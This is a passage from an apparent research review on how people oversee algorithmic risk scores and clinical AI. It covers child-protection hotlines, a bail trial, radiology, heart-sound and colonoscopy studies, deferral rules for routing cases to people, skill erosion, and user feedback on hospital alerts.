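A second comparison comes close to testing the override condition directly. It covers children who scored 20, the highest risk, but whose reports the teams closed. When teams could not see the score, these children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see it, the index was only about 0.1 standard deviations above average. Since the high-scoring children whose reports teams closed after seeing the score later had close to average harm, a rule forcing teams to investigate every such child,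 like Allegheny's high-risk protocol, would have achieved little. The change for these children has a p-value of 0.070, so this result is also tentative.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received a risk score alongside the usual case records. With the score, more of the children ranked at highest risk entered foster care or received services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the study found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

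Access to a score appears to have helped in both counties, but by different routes and on different measures. Repeat reports fell in Northampton. In Colorado they did not clearly fall, but hospital visits did. Repeat reports are the weaker measure because they depend on someone noticing a problem and calling. Part of Northampton's drop may also have occurred because children in foster care no longer live in the home that a neighbour might report. The experiment compared supervisors with and without the score, so it tested for augmentation but did not test for synergy.

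### Where the score did not help

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a less encouraging result. At a first hearing there, the judge either releases the defendant on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or demands cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 hearings. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, together with a recommendation for or against cash bail.

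Nobody can count all of a judge's mistakes, because nobody learns what a defendant who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond. But randomly choosing the hearings in which the judge sees the score lets researchers estimate how many mistakes it prevents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge grants 750 signature bonds in 1,000 hearings without the score, and 600 of those defendants stay out of trouble. In 1,000 hearings with the score, the judge again grants 750, and 620 stay out of trouble. Apart from chance differences, both groups contain the same number of people, N, who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge demanded cash needlessly from N − 600 people in the first group and N − 620 in the second, which is 20 fewer whatever N is. The judge also granted 20 fewer bonds to people who then got into trouble (130 instead of 150), so using the score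 prevented 40 mistakes in all. The method requires that defendants don't know whether the judge saw the score, since knowing might change how they behave.

The real trial showed no such improvement. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from 70 to 76 percent of hearings but didn't change the judge's error rate. The recommendation alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it was harsher. It called for cash bail in about 36 percent of hearings, while the judge imposed it in about 25 percent. The trial had no hearings decided by the recommendation alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results it could have had for the defendants whose behaviour they couldn't observe.

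Vaccaro and colleagues found gains, on average, where the person was better than the AI. In the trial, the judge was better than the AI, but combining the two brought no gain. This is weak evidence about judges in general, because the trial involved only one judge and the analysis used interim data. In a review of risk assessment in criminal justice, Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, finds that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

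In the radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to assess past patients' chest X-rays with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

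The radiologists moved their estimates toward the AI's predictions. They became more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain, and these gains and losses cancelled out. Someone who weighs evidence correctly cannot do worse on average with more of it, so the losses suggest that the radiologists combined the AI's predictions poorly with their own judgment.

Radiologists tend to treat the AI's reading as independent of their own, which can make their decisions worse. For example, a patient might have a 10 percent chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. A shadow on the image triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. If the AI has detected only the same shadow, its prediction should not change the estimate. A radiologist who counts it as new evidence triples the odds again and arrives at 50 percent. Agarwal and colleagues show that this double-counting can leave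 a radiologist worse off than having no AI, whereas giving the AI too little weight cannot do so on its own. They estimate that the best arrangement would give most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. If radiologists learned to combine the evidence properly, far more cases would go to the assisted radiologist.

### Private information, objectives and teamwork

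The Colorado teams and the radiologists both had information that the model lacked. The difference may be how easily they could tell it apart from the information the model used. The Colorado teams were told in training that their tool used family history but not the new allegation. The Allegheny screeners in the glitch study could likewise compare a faulty score with the call and the files. But a radiologist looking at a shadow cannot tell how much the AI's prediction depends on the same shadow. Grimon and Mills even suggest that giving a model more data may not help if it blurs this division of labour. This is plausible, but neither trial could test it because neither varied the model's data.

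The studies also differed in what counted as a good decision. In the bail and radiology studies, it was correctly classifying whether a defendant would have got into trouble or whether specialists saw a disease. A child protection team has to judge whether a visit would help. In Colorado, investigators had already visited 30 percent of the highest-scoring children in the year before the report, so another visit may have added little. The teams may also have cared who bore the burden of investigation. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided teams investigated, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those children.

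The choice of measure follows from the objective and can determine the result. If Grimon and Mills had measured only whether the teams' choices tracked predicted risk, they would have found no effect of the tool. This casts some doubt on the earlier finding from Douglas County, where Eiermann and colleagues saw no significant link between scores and decisions. There was no such link in the larger Colorado county either, yet children there seem to have benefited.

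The Colorado workers had to agree on each decision as a group, while the judge and the radiologists decided alone. A group may be more likely to include someone who notices something not reflected in the score, but there is little evidence for this. Grimon and Mills found no statistically clear difference in benefit between larger and smaller teams, and the county did not assign team size at random. Douglas County also used teams, which mostly discussed why the score was wrong.

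### From one session to years of use

A short experiment cannot show how people's use of a model will change with experience. A participant who sees 30 cases in an afternoon is still getting to know the model, while a call screener may use it thousands of times. The screener may learn where it fails, stop checking it, or grow tired of its warnings and ignore them, which hospitals call alert fatigue. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* and found that only 51 took any account of such changes.

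They propose measuring four effects at the same point in time. Suppose that, a year after the invented hotline launches the model, workers who have never had it find 60 children, and workers who get it that day for the first time find 76. Those who have used it all year find 68, because they now read the files less closely. If the software fails that day, they find only 55.

| Effect after a year (invented figures) | Comparison | Children |
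|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use, against never having it | 76 − 60 = +16 |
| Habituation | A year's use, against first use | 68 − 76 = −8 |
| Global | A year's use, against never having it | 68 − 60 = +8 |
| Skilling | Losing it after a year, against never having it | 55 − 60 = −5 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. A one-day experiment would measure something close to the +16 and miss the rest. The skilling effect can be positive or negative, since people may learn from a model or lose skill by relying on it.

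How researchers assign the tool determines which of these effects they can see. Many trials, including those in Colorado and Dane County, randomise cases, so the same people decide some cases with the score and others without it. The trial will understate the tool's benefit if using it has taught these people what to look for, because they will then do better without the score than people who have never used it. If the tool has instead made them careless about looking up family history, they will do worse, and the trial will overstate the benefit.

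Grimon and Mills looked for such changes and found similar reductions in harm for children who entered during each of the first three quarters of their sample. The benefit disappeared in the last quarter, possibly because those children had little time to visit a hospital before the data ended. The estimates for single quarters are too imprecise to show whether the effect changed over time. In the western county, by contrast, Haim and Vaithianathan found that the score's small effects on decisions faded within two years.

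Randomising people instead of cases gives a clean estimate of the global effect but cannot separate its parts. To separate them, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge", in which some users have the tool throughout, some never have it, some start using it at staggered dates, and some lose it at staggered dates. On any given day, researchers can estimate the immediate effect by comparing new starters with people who have never used the tool, and habituation by comparing long-term users with new starters. They can estimate the skilling effect by comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it.

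The design makes estimates less precise because it divides the users among many groups, and a single hotline may have too few screeners to fill them. It also assumes that one person's decisions don't depend on what colleagues have seen, which can't be true of teams that discuss each report together. An agency like the one in Colorado would have to assign whole teams and keep members of different teams apart, but its teams draw on a pool of about 170 workers and change from day to day. The model also has to stay the same throughout the trial, and Allegheny's developers dropped half of their model within two years of its launch.

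## What reviewers see, which cases they get, and how they keep their skill

The well-informed worker at the invented hotline could tell better than the poorly informed one which recommendations to reject, though both used the same model. An agency can't create this skill just by telling staff to have it, but it controls what they see on the screen, which cases they get, how much time and authority they have, and how often they work without the model's help.

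### What the screen shows, and when

A screen can show only a score, or it can add the model's confidence or an explanation of which facts produced the score. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither addition made a detectable difference on average, though explanations may help people who also learn the right answers. Mitchell and colleagues add that users rarely read explanations closely, and that an explanation can be wrong or anchor people to the answer it supports. In studies they cite, people took fluent wording or the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate.

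An explanation is probably most useful when it contains something the user can check. Suppose the invented hotline's screen lists two earlier reports at an address as the reason for a high score. A worker who knows the family never lived there can tell that the software has matched the wrong records. A confidence of 90 percent gives the worker nothing to check, and the model may have calculated it from the same wrong records.

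Designers can also change when the advice appears. Cognitive forcing is any step that makes users think a case through before they can accept the machine's answer. The usual version hides the advice until the user has recorded a first judgement, to keep the advice from anchoring that judgement. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, partly because the record lets an agency see how often the advice changed a user's mind.

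Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether judging first helps people notice a failing system. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. A random half saw the recommendation before hearing the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Both groups had read that the AI was 96 percent accurate when its makers validated it.

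The researchers edited the recommendations so that the AI became less accurate over time. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell as the AI's did, from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the last block, the group that judged first scored 52 percent and the group that saw the advice first scored 65 percent, the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted. With 24 people in each group, the 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. But the results show no sign of the benefit that designers of such systems expect from judging first.

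The judge-first group's accuracy before seeing the advice did not decline across the four blocks, so tiredness or harder recordings cannot explain the fall in final accuracy. These participants gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed. In the last block the AI's advice was always wrong, so anyone who changed an answer to match it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

They also became less confident in their initial answers, even though those answers were no worse than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system doubted themselves before they doubted the system. In the procedure they describe, participants never learned the right answer, so they could tell from a disagreement only that either they or the AI was wrong.

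Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants (3 from each group) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed. Anyone who understood what was happening in the last block could have scored 100 percent by reversing every recommendation.

A real system would seldom fail so quickly or so completely, and a real doctor could examine the patient, so these rates may not carry over to a hospital. But the experiment shows how hard it is to recognise a malfunction from a few dozen cases seen one at a time. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better able to recognise one, because their monitoring tools can detect a shift across many patients. In Allegheny, a daily count of database queries that returned zero might have exposed the fault sooner than any screener could.

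### Which cases go to a person

The participants in the heart-sound experiment reviewed every recommendation. Deferral is a rule that sends some cases to a person and lets the model decide the rest. A case should go to a person when

(chance that the person errs × cost of the error) + cost of the review < chance that the model errs × cost of the error

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications, 800 easy and 200 hard. The model is wrong on 2 percent of the easy applications and 30 percent of the hard ones. A loan officer is wrong on 10 percent of the easy ones, perhaps through boredom or haste, and 15 percent of the hard ones.

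| Who decides (invented figures) | Errors on easy cases | Errors on hard cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Person alone | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Model decides easy cases, person decides hard ones | 16 | 30 | 46 |
| Person decides 200 cases chosen at random, model the rest | 29 | 54 | 83 |

The officer makes more errors than the model overall but still improves the result by taking the hard cases. These 200 reviews prevent 30 errors, or about one for every seven reviews, so they are worthwhile if a wrong decision costs the lender more than about seven times as much as a review. But nobody reviews the 16 easy applications that the model gets wrong.

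If the lender also referred 200 of the easy applications to the officer as a precaution, total errors would rise from 46 to 62, because the officer makes more errors than the model on easy cases.

The lender doesn't know in advance which applications are hard, so it relies on the model's uncertainty signals to find them. If those signals were no better than chance, the result would be the last row of the table, which is worse than using the model alone. At least 70 of the 200 referrals have to be hard cases before deferral reduces errors. A model can easily miss its hard cases, because the missing or wrong information that causes an error may also raise the model's confidence. The Allegheny glitch shows the danger, because under the county's later rules a mistakenly low score could have led the software to preselect the option not to investigate.

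Deferral also fails if the reviewer has too much to do. If a backlog leaves the officer so little time that the error rate on hard cases doubles from 15 to 30 percent, the split produces 76 errors, the same number as the model alone, and the lender has also paid for 200 reviews. Even without a backlog, the error rate may exceed 15 percent if the lender measured it when officers handled a mix of cases, because a day of only hard cases is more tiring.

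Letting people choose cases to review, as well as receive them, is one remedy for a model that misses its hard cases. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a system for reading prostate scans that sends uncertain ones to manual review. Its users should also pass a scan to a radiologist, and record why, if the image is poor or the output doesn't seem to fit it. This can catch some of the errors that the model makes confidently, but only if someone still looks at the scans.

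### Time, authority and the price of disagreeing

German banks use both routes. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied how these banks decide on consumer loans of up to about one million euros. The researchers held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the others worked for organisations such as debt advice services, the financial regulator and a credit agency.

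The bank's software combines its own records with a credit agency's score and displays a traffic light. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should reject it. Yellow means the software has no clear answer, and the adviser must contact a risk analyst. The analyst considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the software. Staff can also bypass the software if an application doesn't fit its form.

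One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the payment easily covered the gap, but the software treated him as having no income. The adviser could correct this because he had information from outside the software. The Allegheny screeners and Colorado teams also had such information. When a bank moves applications online, its reviewers may have only the data the software uses, because some online forms have no field for explaining an unusual situation.

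Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they know. The risk analysts have this authority, but Züger and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee better decisions. Another adviser described colleagues who turned down a sound application because the bank had once lost money on a different customer in the same industry. Overrides like this resemble the poorly informed worker's swaps.

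Even staff with the authority to disagree may find it safer not to. Züger and colleagues report that staff who fear serious consequences for a wrong decision can spend longer examining a case yet be less willing to depart from the recommendation. The extra time will not improve overrides if reviewers spend it looking for reasons to agree. Allan Tucker, an AI researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, makes a similar point about doctors, who may expect to have to defend overruling an AI if they turn out to be wrong. Albright also explained the behaviour of Kentucky's judges in terms of who takes the blame. An agency could reduce this pressure by asking staff to justify some of the recommendations they accept as well as those they reject.

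Pay and promotion also affect how reviewers treat recommendations. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the volume of lending has a reason to accept a doubtful recommendation to approve a loan, while one whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts has a reason to be cautious. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody should review an output if they benefit from its approval, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

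Züger and colleagues do not list time among their factors, perhaps because these banks send only some applications to an analyst. Time matters more where a reviewer must approve a constant stream of outputs. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the cases become more complex. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that staff may adapt to the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the software times each review can leave the page open.

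Many bank staff also misunderstood the system they were supposed to question. Some advisers called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules set by the bank. Staff who think the software has learned from thousands of past loans may defer to it more than they would to rules written by their own management.

The study explains why a reviewer might or might not speak up, but it does not measure how much any of these conditions matters. Züger and colleagues relied on what experts told them and did not compare loan decisions made under different conditions. Most of the lenders' employees considered human expertise superior to the software, but this is weak evidence because one would expect them to say so whether or not it was true.

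### Skill that goes unused

Experience partly protects reviewers from bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. If using a model gradually erodes the skill that reviewers gain from experience, they will become more like the inexperienced radiologists.

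In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument that automation can erode the skills operators need to take over from a machine. The paper is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The skills needed to take over fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may have become an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal.

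Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them write down the readings does not help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge calls monitoring "an impossible task" when an employer has installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, since the operator then has no good standard for checking those decisions.

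A plant operator may wait months for a failure, but a call screener handles cases all day and keeps practising most of the job. The screener's skill at risk is the narrower one of piecing together a family's history from the files, which the score now summarises. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on skills that their operators had learned before automation and that the next generation would never acquire. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same question about screeners who have never worked without a score.

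The most discussed evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

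Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The doctors were still using the AI on other days, although many reports describe the drop as what happens when doctors lose the AI.

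The study has no comparison group, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors tired or rushed. The actual increase was larger, because the analysis leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study does not report how long doctors spent looking for growths, which strongly affects how many they find. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that could be due to chance.

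Another figure from the study, reported in Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, is also a reason for caution. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it. Randomised trials have found that such tools raise detection by about 8 percentage points. The shortfall may be chance, but a change in the workload or the mix of patients could also explain it, by lowering detection whether the AI was on or off.

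A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Examinations with a growth of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
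|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using the AI. Adjusted for differences between patients, their results once the AI was removed were almost the same as before they had it, so they seem neither to have lost skill nor to have learned much from it. Some of them performed very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. The doctors also estimated the size of each growth themselves.

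Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect seen in the Polish doctors may have been temporary. They cite an eye-tracking study in which people's gaze travelled less when such a tool was on. Doctors who use the AI on some days might carry this habit over to days without it, then lose the habit once the AI is gone for good. That would be a change in attention, which is easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would still harm patients whenever the AI was off or missed something. Neither study included doctors who never used the AI, so neither measures what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect.

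Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and ask a person to approve some of the steps. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them, so the person falls back on shortcuts. In one study they cite, experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also argue that the person loses the knowledge needed to judge the agent's work, because the agent does the tasks that would have maintained it.

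Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns a document for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as its plan unfolds. This is a good reason to think that overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that the overseer's skill declines. Their evidence for a decline is largely people's own accounts and studies of other tasks, including one that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this evidence measures whether someone who has overseen agents for a year catches fewer errors than before. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) reports that 17 percent of the workplace risk scenarios it analyses describe workers who stop questioning or checking an agent's output, but these are not observed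 cases.

The simplest remedy is practice. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. Deferral normally gives routine work to the machine and leaves people with the unusual cases and the failures. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) therefore proposes giving people some tasks that the machine would handle better, and giving junior staff a planned sequence of tasks with less and less help.

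If the loan officer at the invented lender decides 50 of the easy applications for practice, the lender should expect 4 more errors, because the officer is wrong on 10 percent of them and the model on 2 percent. Practice therefore reduces total errors if, without it, the officer's error rate on the 200 hard cases would rise by more than 2 percentage points. The lender could avoid the extra errors by having the officer practice on closed applications whose outcome it already knows, and the officer would then also learn the right answer.

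Judging every case before seeing the AI's recommendation may be worth keeping, although it takes more time per patient and did not help people notice a failing AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it might preserve diagnostic skill, but nobody has yet tested this over months of use.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors in the machine's output. Anyone who misses them would get a break, a different task or more training. Bainbridge had warned against making a machine fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. A little less trust might be an improvement for people who trust a failing system as much as the heart-sound participants did. But whenever a reviewer missed a planted error, the agency would have to intercept it before it could affect a real family or patient.

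## Collecting feedback from the people who use the system

End-user feedback is what users tell a system or its makers about its output, either deliberately, through ratings, corrections, override reasons and comments, or indirectly, through their actions. A call screener who notices that a score is based on another family's records can ignore the score, but the next screener will encounter the same error unless someone tells the people who maintain the software. Most published figures on feedback come from hospitals, where alerts and recommendations appear in the electronic patient record.

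### What each channel records

| Channel | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agree/disagree button | Whether the user accepted one output | What was wrong with it, and what the users who didn't click thought |
| Rating, such as a smiling or frowning face | How satisfied the user was | Whether the complaint concerns this output or the software in general |
| Corrected output | What the user would have put instead | Whether the edit fixes an error or reflects taste, and whether anyone checked the outputs left unedited |
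| Override reason | Why the user claims to have departed from the advice | Whether that was the real reason or the quickest one to enter |
| Free-text comment | Details nobody thought to ask about | How common the problem is |
| Behaviour, such as ignoring an alert | What the user did | Why |

Software can record overrides without asking users anything, but an override is ambiguous feedback. It can mean that the model was wrong, that the case was an exception to a sound rule, or that the user was busy. At the invented hotline, workers overrode the model on 100 calls, and the model was right on 45 of them. They also followed it on 205 of the 260 calls where it was wrong. If the agency treated every override as an error report, 45 percent of the reports would be mistaken, and the agency would miss 79 percent of the model's errors.

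Feedback is even harder to interpret when users do nothing. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan clinics, where a language model advised clinicians through the record software. The clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of encounters, perhaps because they disagreed with the advice, had nothing to add or never read it. Accepting advice doesn't show that it was good, either. Physicians who reviewed the records found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes.

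*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless judges a language model in hospital records mainly by whether clinicians accept each answer, as shown by their feedback. It argues that an accurate answer is no use if clinicians won't act on it. Acceptance is therefore a sensible measure of whether people find a tool useful, but in Kenya it would have counted 67 harmful recommendations as successes.

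### 47 million alerts in two health systems

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) counted the feedback clinicians left on alerts at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The alerts followed fixed rules, such as warning the anaesthetist if a heart patient has not had a certain drug before surgery. The study excluded predictive models because neither organisation had yet built a similar way to collect feedback on them. Its data also end in June 2022, so the feedback rates may not apply to today's risk scores or language models.

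Every alert showed a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face. Clicking a face opened a window for a comment, which reached the team responsible for the alerts by email within moments, with details of the alert and the patient's visit attached. Clinicians who rejected an alert's recommendation could also type a comment in the alert itself, and the team read these override comments on the next working day.

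| January 2019 to June 2022 | Mass General Brigham | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 21,334,937 | 26,127,233 |
| Comments left with a rating | 2,033 (0.009%) | 606 (0.002%) |
| Override comments | 393,444 (1.8%) | 229,826 (0.9%) |
| Negative ratings | 58.8% of 6,028 | 80.3% of 767 |

Rubins and colleagues think clinicians left far more override comments because the comment box was already part of the task. The percentages understate how often people responded to alerts that interrupted their work, since 26 percent of the alerts at Mass General Brigham and 58 percent at Vanderbilt didn't interrupt anyone. If nearly all the override comments came from interruptive alerts, the rates for those alerts would be about 2.5 percent at Mass General Brigham and 2.1 percent at Vanderbilt, which are much closer than the overall percentages.

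Two members of the research team sorted a random sample of 100 rating comments and 100 override comments.

| Subject of the comment | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for an exception | 22% | "Patient discharging today" |
| Alert appeared wrongly | 19% | "Lab results were not abnormal" |
| Alert reached the wrong person | 14% | "Not on primary team" |
| Alert lacked information that the record didn't hold in a usable form | 12% | "Verbal with patient" |
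| User accepted the alert or supplied what it asked for | 10% | "Will send text" |
| Frustration with alerts | 8% | "STOP SHOWING ME THIS. STOP." |
| User misunderstood the alert | 6% | "No home meds to reconcile" |
| Suggestion for a better display | 6% | "It would be helpful to also provide the date if possible" |
| Praise | 5% | "This is a useful BPA" (the software's name for an alert) |

About a third of the comments accepted the alert or gave a reason for an exception, without criticizing the alert. The exact shares mean little because the sample gave override comments and rating comments equal weight, although override comments outnumbered rating comments by more than 200 to 1.

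The comments were most useful when they led someone to investigate. One alert was meant to warn anaesthetists about patients taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, a group of antidepressants that can interact with drugs used in anaesthesia. To make it easier to take a screenshot for a document about the alert, staff changed the rule so that it appeared for every adult, and the changed rule went live by mistake. Negative ratings arrived within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team fixed the rule within four hours of the mistake. By then the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters, compared with an average of 1.5 a day after the repair. Reports through the IT help desk took longer to reach the team.

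One override comment revealed a less obvious fault. An alert warned that a patient having heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker in the previous 24 hours, and a clinician replied that the patient had "already received beta blocker". The patient had taken carvedilol, a beta blocker missing from the alert's list. Adding it cut alerts by 97 percent, so nearly all the earlier alerts were presumably false. Rubins and colleagues do not report how many clinicians had dismissed the alert before this one explained why.

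Another alert asked doctors to assign each patient to a primary team, and it kept appearing at a small community hospital that had no such teams. A user there complained, and the developers turned it off for that hospital.

The response to complaints about a set of alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is harder to judge. Clinicians kept telling the team that their patients did not have sepsis and that they could not see why the alerts had appeared. The team decided that the main problem was a lack of explanation and added the risk factors, vital signs and laboratory values behind each alert. Clinicians seemed to like the change, but the alerts appeared as often as before, so if the clinicians were right about their patients, the change did not reduce false alarms.

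Rubins and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and did not compare feedback with other ways of finding faults. Their organisations also ran software that looks for unusual numbers of alerts, which should detect a jump from one or two a day to 2,042 in a morning. It would have been less likely to detect the fault in the beta blocker alert if carvedilol had been missing from the list from the start, because the false alarms would then have been part of the normal count. User comments are probably most valuable for faults like that one, although users have nothing to comment on when a rule wrongly fails to produce an alert.

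### When answering is part of the work

Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) report a much higher response rate in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*. TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a machine learning tool that flags possible sepsis. The study covers its use at five Johns Hopkins hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. When the tool flagged a patient, an icon appeared in the clinician's patient list. Clicking the icon opened a page where the clinician could see why and record whether they believed the patient had sepsis. Clinicians did not have to respond, but they did so for 28,243 of the 31,591 flagged patient visits (89 percent), and for 73 percent within three hours.

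The doctor had to answer the TREWS question anyway to treat the patient, whereas a frowning face collects an opinion about software. The question also appeared rarely. The 1,965 clinicians who responded averaged about 14 evaluations each over the whole study, while Mass General Brigham showed almost 600 alerts for every clinician who ever left an override comment. The Johns Hopkins hospitals had also sent educators to explain the tool, and project staff tracked its use in weekly emails. The study cannot separate the effects of these differences. Two of the researchers, Henry and Saria, are entitled to revenue from the tool.

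Even with a high response rate, clinicians' answers were not always right. They confirmed 38 percent of all the alerts they evaluated, and 71 percent of those for patients whom the researchers later identified as having sepsis. Some of the patients in the other 29 percent may not yet have had sepsis when the clinician answered, since the tool is meant to give early warning. But during evening and night shifts, clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts about patients with sepsis, even after the researchers adjusted for the patients' condition. Henry and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads made dismissing an alert seem faster.

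### Feedback on newer systems

Many more hospitals now need feedback from the people who use their AI systems. According to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 66 percent of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2025 and 77 percent used generative AI.

Response rates for the newer tools are still low. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a Brussels hospital that answers questions about a patient's record. In a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, users rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8 percent). After the hospital opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students, 1,028 people used it between May and October 2025 and left 190 ratings, on fewer than 1 percent of its answers. Griot and colleagues think the rate was higher in the pilot because the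 volunteers were unusually keen and knew that researchers were watching. They also suggest that busy clinicians don't make extra clicks to rate an answer that is good enough.

The pilot's comments show that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can mean little without an explanation. One physician gave a thumbs-up to an answer but wrote that it had misreported which eye muscles a surgeon had operated on. Another reported a hallucination, meaning a statement the model had made up, because the answer mentioned palliative care and the notes did not, but added that doctors really were considering it. Someone who counted only the ratings would have recorded the answer with the wrong eye muscles as a success and the true statement about palliative care as a failure.

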